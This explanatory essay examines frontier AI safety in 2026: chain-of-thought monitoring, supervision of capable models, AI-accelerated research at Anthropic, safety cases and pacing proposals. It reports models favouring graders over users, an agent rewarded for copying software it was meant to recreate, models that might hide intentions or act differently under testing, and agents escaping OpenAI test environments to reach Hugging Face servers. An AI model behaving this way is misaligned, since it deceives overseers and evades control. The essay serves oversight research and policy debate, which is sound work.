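Training can make good behaviour harder to interpret. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises earlier work with OpenAI which found that, as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly put a grader's preferences ahead of users' requests. A model that has learned to satisfy graders could do well on an alignment test without having the aims the test is supposed to detect.

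The number of tests also limits what a company can learn. If a model misbehaves in none of 10,000 independent test runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, ten million real tasks would produce about 3,000 failures. A company can accept that if each failure wastes a customer's afternoon, but the test is far too small if a single failure could do permanent harm.

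For now, companies can often rely on a simpler argument, that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe whatever its goals. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But the simpler argument becomes weaker as models improve. Once a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the company needs evidence about the model's goals.

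### Reading a model's reasoning

A model's chain of thought is the most accessible evidence about its aims. A model's monitorability is how much an observer can learn from that reasoning about what the model is doing or about to do. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile".

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra in September, Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI says it takes the trend seriously and needs ways of checking alignment that don't depend on the chain of thought. Astra also did better than its predecessor on OpenAI's alignment tests, so it may be safer as well as harder to check, but this is a good trade only if those tests measure alignment accurately.

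A further loss of monitorability would weaken several safeguards at once, because they all depend on a model's written reasoning reflecting what it is doing. Companies use this reasoning to watch agents at work and to notice when a model suspects it is being tested. Outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack used it to find out why the agents had acted as they did.

Competition could make this more likely. Fortune (2026) reports that some safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that lets a model do more of its thinking without writing it down. They were less worried about Astra than about rivals who might take the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. A standard would help because a company that kept its models readable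 could otherwise lose to a rival whose opaque design was cheaper or more capable.

Companies can also avoid making the problem worse. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends against giving automated graders access to a model's reasoning during training. If graders penalised bad intentions in the reasoning, the model might keep those intentions but learn not to write them down.

Researchers are also trying to read a model's internal activity directly, as Goodfire plans to do at OpenAI. But reviewers for the Future of Life Institute object that "detection is not prevention". A company that discovers a model's bad intentions still has to correct them or stop using the model, and the correction might only teach the model to hide them.

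### Supervising work that people can't check

To train and supervise a model, a company must be able to tell good work from bad. This gets harder when people can't understand the model's work or don't have time to read it all.

OpenAI wants to use AI to help supervise AI, hoping that supervision will improve as the models do. It has found that AI-written criticism helps people notice flaws, and it has used the reasoning of its o1 model to improve that model's alignment. OpenAI believes that people can use more intelligent systems to align superintelligence, but says this is "not yet proven".

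The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that oversight of AI agents still needs much improvement. The investigators relied on AI agents for much of the analysis but considered the agents' judgment significantly worse than that of human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones. He also said that there aren't good approaches for understanding what many AI agents are doing when they work together. This investigation was difficult mostly because there was so much material to review. Future supervisors may have to review just as much, produced by systems that are better at the work than the supervisors are.

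One proposed solution is a chain in which people check a modest model, that model helps check a slightly stronger one, and so on. Suppose each step has an independent 95% chance of passing on the intended aims. After ten steps, the chance that every step has worked is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The 95% figure is invented, and a company could improve the odds by having people check the later models too. It would need to be able to notice a mistake at step four before that step's model had helped approve six successors.

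The best reason for optimism is that checking can be much easier than doing. A computer can verify each step of a formal mathematical proof that no person could have found. OpenAI hopes that AI will make similar formal checks practical for other work. This could help a lot with software, where people can sometimes state exactly what a program must and must not do. It would help less with judging whether a research plan is wise, because no one can write a complete formal definition of the right answer.

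If supervision fails, training can make a model worse. OpenAI's scoring has already rewarded an agent for copying software it was supposed to recreate. With more capable models, the same kind of mistake could affect tasks where nobody knows what an honest answer looks like.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The last assumption, that there is enough time, depends partly on how much AI accelerates its own development. In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, and a model can lead a lot of work without making research much faster. The company had found no sustained doubling of research speed at that point.

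A doubling of the rate of AI progress matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold there. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research is a plausible cause.

Anthropic's view changed within three months. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors) reports that in August the company didn't believe its models had reached the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that in September it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't met the threshold.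 The next day, it told investors that the company had met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic says it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner points out that the two November statements can both be true.

METR had published its own findings on 5 November, after 11 weeks of examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores alone had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Rodriguez reports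 that METR's best guess is that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the speed-up.

There are good reasons to treat these numbers with care. AP reports that the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and that METR's own researchers disagreed about some of the findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other companies how to go faster. The second reason is serious. He also says that many of METR's conclusions match his own.

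Without inside access, the public might not have noticed the change. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looks only at released models can still argue that the pace has barely changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration is much clearer when unreleased models are included. METR also thinks it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold in July.

How far the acceleration can go depends on the parts of research that AI doesn't yet speed up. Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. These estimates came from interviews and informal polls, and may well be too high. But suppose they are right, and that AI speeds up a share a of all the necessary work by 12 times and leaves the rest unchanged. If research as a whole goes twice as fast, then

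1 / (1 − a + a/12) = 2, so a ≈ 0.55

The remaining 45% would limit the total speed-up to about 1/0.45, or 2.2 times, however fast AI did its share. On these numbers, research can speed up much further only if AI takes over more of the remaining work.

METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent this. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But according to McCandlish, METR also concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. An extrapolation that assumes it soon will can warn of what could happen, but it is a weak basis for a forecast.

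### A year to prepare

Even without further acceleration, a safeguard that takes a long time to build can arrive too late. Let L₀ be a model's time horizon today, the length of task it can complete, and d the number of months in which this length doubles. After t months, the length is

L(t) = L₀ × 2^(t/d)

If the length doubles every four months and a safeguard or rule takes a year to prepare, then

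2^(12/4) = 2³ = 8

A company that started work when its agents could complete a one-day task would finish when they could complete an eight-day task. To have the safeguard ready in time, it would need to set its warning threshold at an eighth of the dangerous level. If testing the model and agreeing on the result took another three months, the threshold would have to be lower still:

2^(15/4) ≈ 13.5

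The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays constant, that the danger grows with task length, and that nobody updates the safeguard while building it. Each assumption could be wrong. For example, a model that can work for eight days on well-defined programming tasks may still fail at a messy real project, and a safeguard such as cutting off internet access might work equally well for one-day and eight-day tasks.

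The trend may also change. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that by 2030 progress will slow because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. If the doubling time lengthened to eight months, the tasks AI can do would become less than three times as long in a year, but if it shortened to two months, they would become 64 times as long. A company that doesn't know which will happen should plan for the shorter doubling time, because having a safeguard ready late is much worse than having it ready early.

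OpenAI's experience shows that companies can waste the lead time they have. Sixteen months after publishing a framework with no safeguard standard for Critical models, OpenAI was still working out which protections Astra required. In August, it was moving paused work on Astra to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work. The pause was the right response, but it worked because OpenAI was willing to wait and the missing protections took only weeks to build. Waiting for a method of controlling superintelligence would be much harder, because finding one could take years and such a method might not exist.

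Laws take even longer to prepare than most safeguards. Amodei pointed out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that in four years models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. A law that takes effect when developers reach a measurable level of automation could reduce the delay, because legislators could debate it before anyone knew when developers would reach that level.

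### Slowing down to gain time

A company can also gain time by slowing development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers should slow down enough to handle the risks. He considers stopping neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states could then build powerful AI first and people would lose great benefits. He proposes legislation that includes risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier.

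Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks to better secure its weights and improve its alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days.

The length of the wait makes a big difference. Suppose that a company would otherwise build a new model every four months, that each model can complete tasks twice as long as the last, and that the waiting period adds its full length to each cycle. In a year, task length would grow by

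no wait: 2^(12/4) = 8 times

14 days: 2^(12/4.5) ≈ 6.3 times

60 days: 2^(12/6) = 4 times

90 days: 2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 times

In practice, the wait would probably have less effect, because researchers could keep working with older models. Still, a 90-day rule could give the people who build safeguards much more time, whereas Anthropic's 14-day wait, which Amodei calls an experiment, would hardly change the outcome.

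Critics doubt that outsiders can verify the slowdown. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pre-training, and that the company decides which work counts as safety research, which is exempt from the 14-day rule. Before Amodei presented the six-week postponement as a safety measure, Anthropic had told investors about a delay of more than a month. This makes the delay more credible, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk, but makes it look less like a new concession. Embedded evaluators could check the dates and how each model is used if Anthropic gave them the necessary records.

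A more basic objection is to Anthropic's strategy of leading the field to set an example, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". He admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is encouraging others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and that its idea of good safety is still "woefully inadequate". Amodei's case is therefore strongest where he asks for binding rules, because those would slow Anthropic's rivals too. But even with the extra time, companies would still have to work out how to supervise a system that is more capable than its supervisors.

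### The case for safety cases

Safety cases are meant to force companies to confront such gaps. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* proposes that developers use them to explain why their systems are sufficiently safe, either voluntarily or because a regulator requires it. Under a threshold system, a company can often continue unless a test reveals a danger. If it had to make a safety case, it would need positive reasons to continue, so a lack of evidence would count against the model.

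Other industries have long used safety cases, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about applying them to frontier AI as nascent. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star", a goal it is still working towards. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal deployment or public release.

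The outside assessors at OpenAI will test parts of such an argument. Mowshowitz lists the four claims that Apollo will examine:

1. Training didn't reward models for subverting human control.
2. Strong tests don't bring out such behaviour.
3. Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about subverting control, people could detect it.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If nobody could have detected an attempt, the absence of known attempts would be very weak evidence. Unlike a list of good test scores, a written safety case shows such connections, so critics can attack the weakest one.

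The agent's escape at OpenAI in September shows both the value and the limits of this approach. OpenAI had written down its assumption that the agent couldn't reach the live internet, so staff could identify exactly what had gone wrong, but documenting the assumption didn't ensure that it was true.

Safety cases for more capable AI systems have a problem that those for aircraft don't, because a model might study the criteria for its own approval and behave differently when tested. It might also have helped to write the tests or the safety case. Companies would need evidence that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, such as limits on what it can physically reach. If they can't produce enough of it, they should conclude that the system isn't ready, and safety cases are useful for longer-term risks only if companies are willing to accept that conclusion.

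### Gradual change and resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that society will face such a sudden test. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes inventing AI methods from using them across the economy. Hospitals, banks and governments have to redesign their work, train people and satisfy regulators before they can rely on a new system, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the largest effects to spread over decades, with many chances to correct course.

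They favour resilience, which means making society better able to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, whoever causes it. Better computer security, for example, protects a hospital from both an attacker with an open-weight model and an escaped agent. Resilience also doesn't require anyone to predict when superintelligence will arrive or to trust a company's alignment tests. The attack on Hugging Face gives some support to this view, since the company's own security team stopped the intrusion.

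The same attack also exposes a weakness in the argument from slow adoption. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's servers even though Hugging Face hadn't adopted them. AI companies also use their new models themselves almost immediately. If AI can speed up its own development inside a few companies, capabilities could grow a lot before most of the economy has adapted to the previous generation of models.

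Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that METR measured progress mainly on well-specified tasks, and that high scores don't give a model power over hospitals or armies. The evidence for rapid change does have this gap. Resilience is worth building whichever side is right, because it also reduces short-term harm. But it works best against harms from which society can recover, so it protects less against the case that worries MIRI most.

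### What the Index reviewers find missing

The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute give the companies some credit for their efforts on longer-term risks. They mention Anthropic's classifiers, OpenAI's call for institutions that could slow development, Google DeepMind's commitments on monitoring and Meta's provisions on loss of control. But they consider these efforts "entirely inadequate" for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. They also describe the Chinese companies' reliance on government guidance as "complete passivity".

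The institute is just as critical of the companies' support for a pause. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the option, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under verifiable terms. None promised to stop first, and the proposals didn't define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Requiring everyone to stop together makes sense for a company that fears a careless rival, but it also means that no company has to act until the hardest diplomatic problem, getting agreement across those countries, has been solved.

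The companies can fairly object that these judgments predate OpenAI's pauses, its embedded assessors and Anthropic's waiting period. The reviewers also grade against an absolute standard and don't identify any company or country with an adequate plan. OpenAI has since run alignment tests for Astra, acting on part of the institute's advice to assess risks before broad internal use.

Later events have also strengthened the criticism. Agents escaped from OpenAI's test environments, monitoring a leading model's reasoning became harder, and Anthropic concluded that it had met its threshold for faster research. The newer measures would help companies notice and respond to problems, and a longer waiting period could give them more time to do so. But none of these measures has been shown to control a system more capable than the people and models that supervise it.
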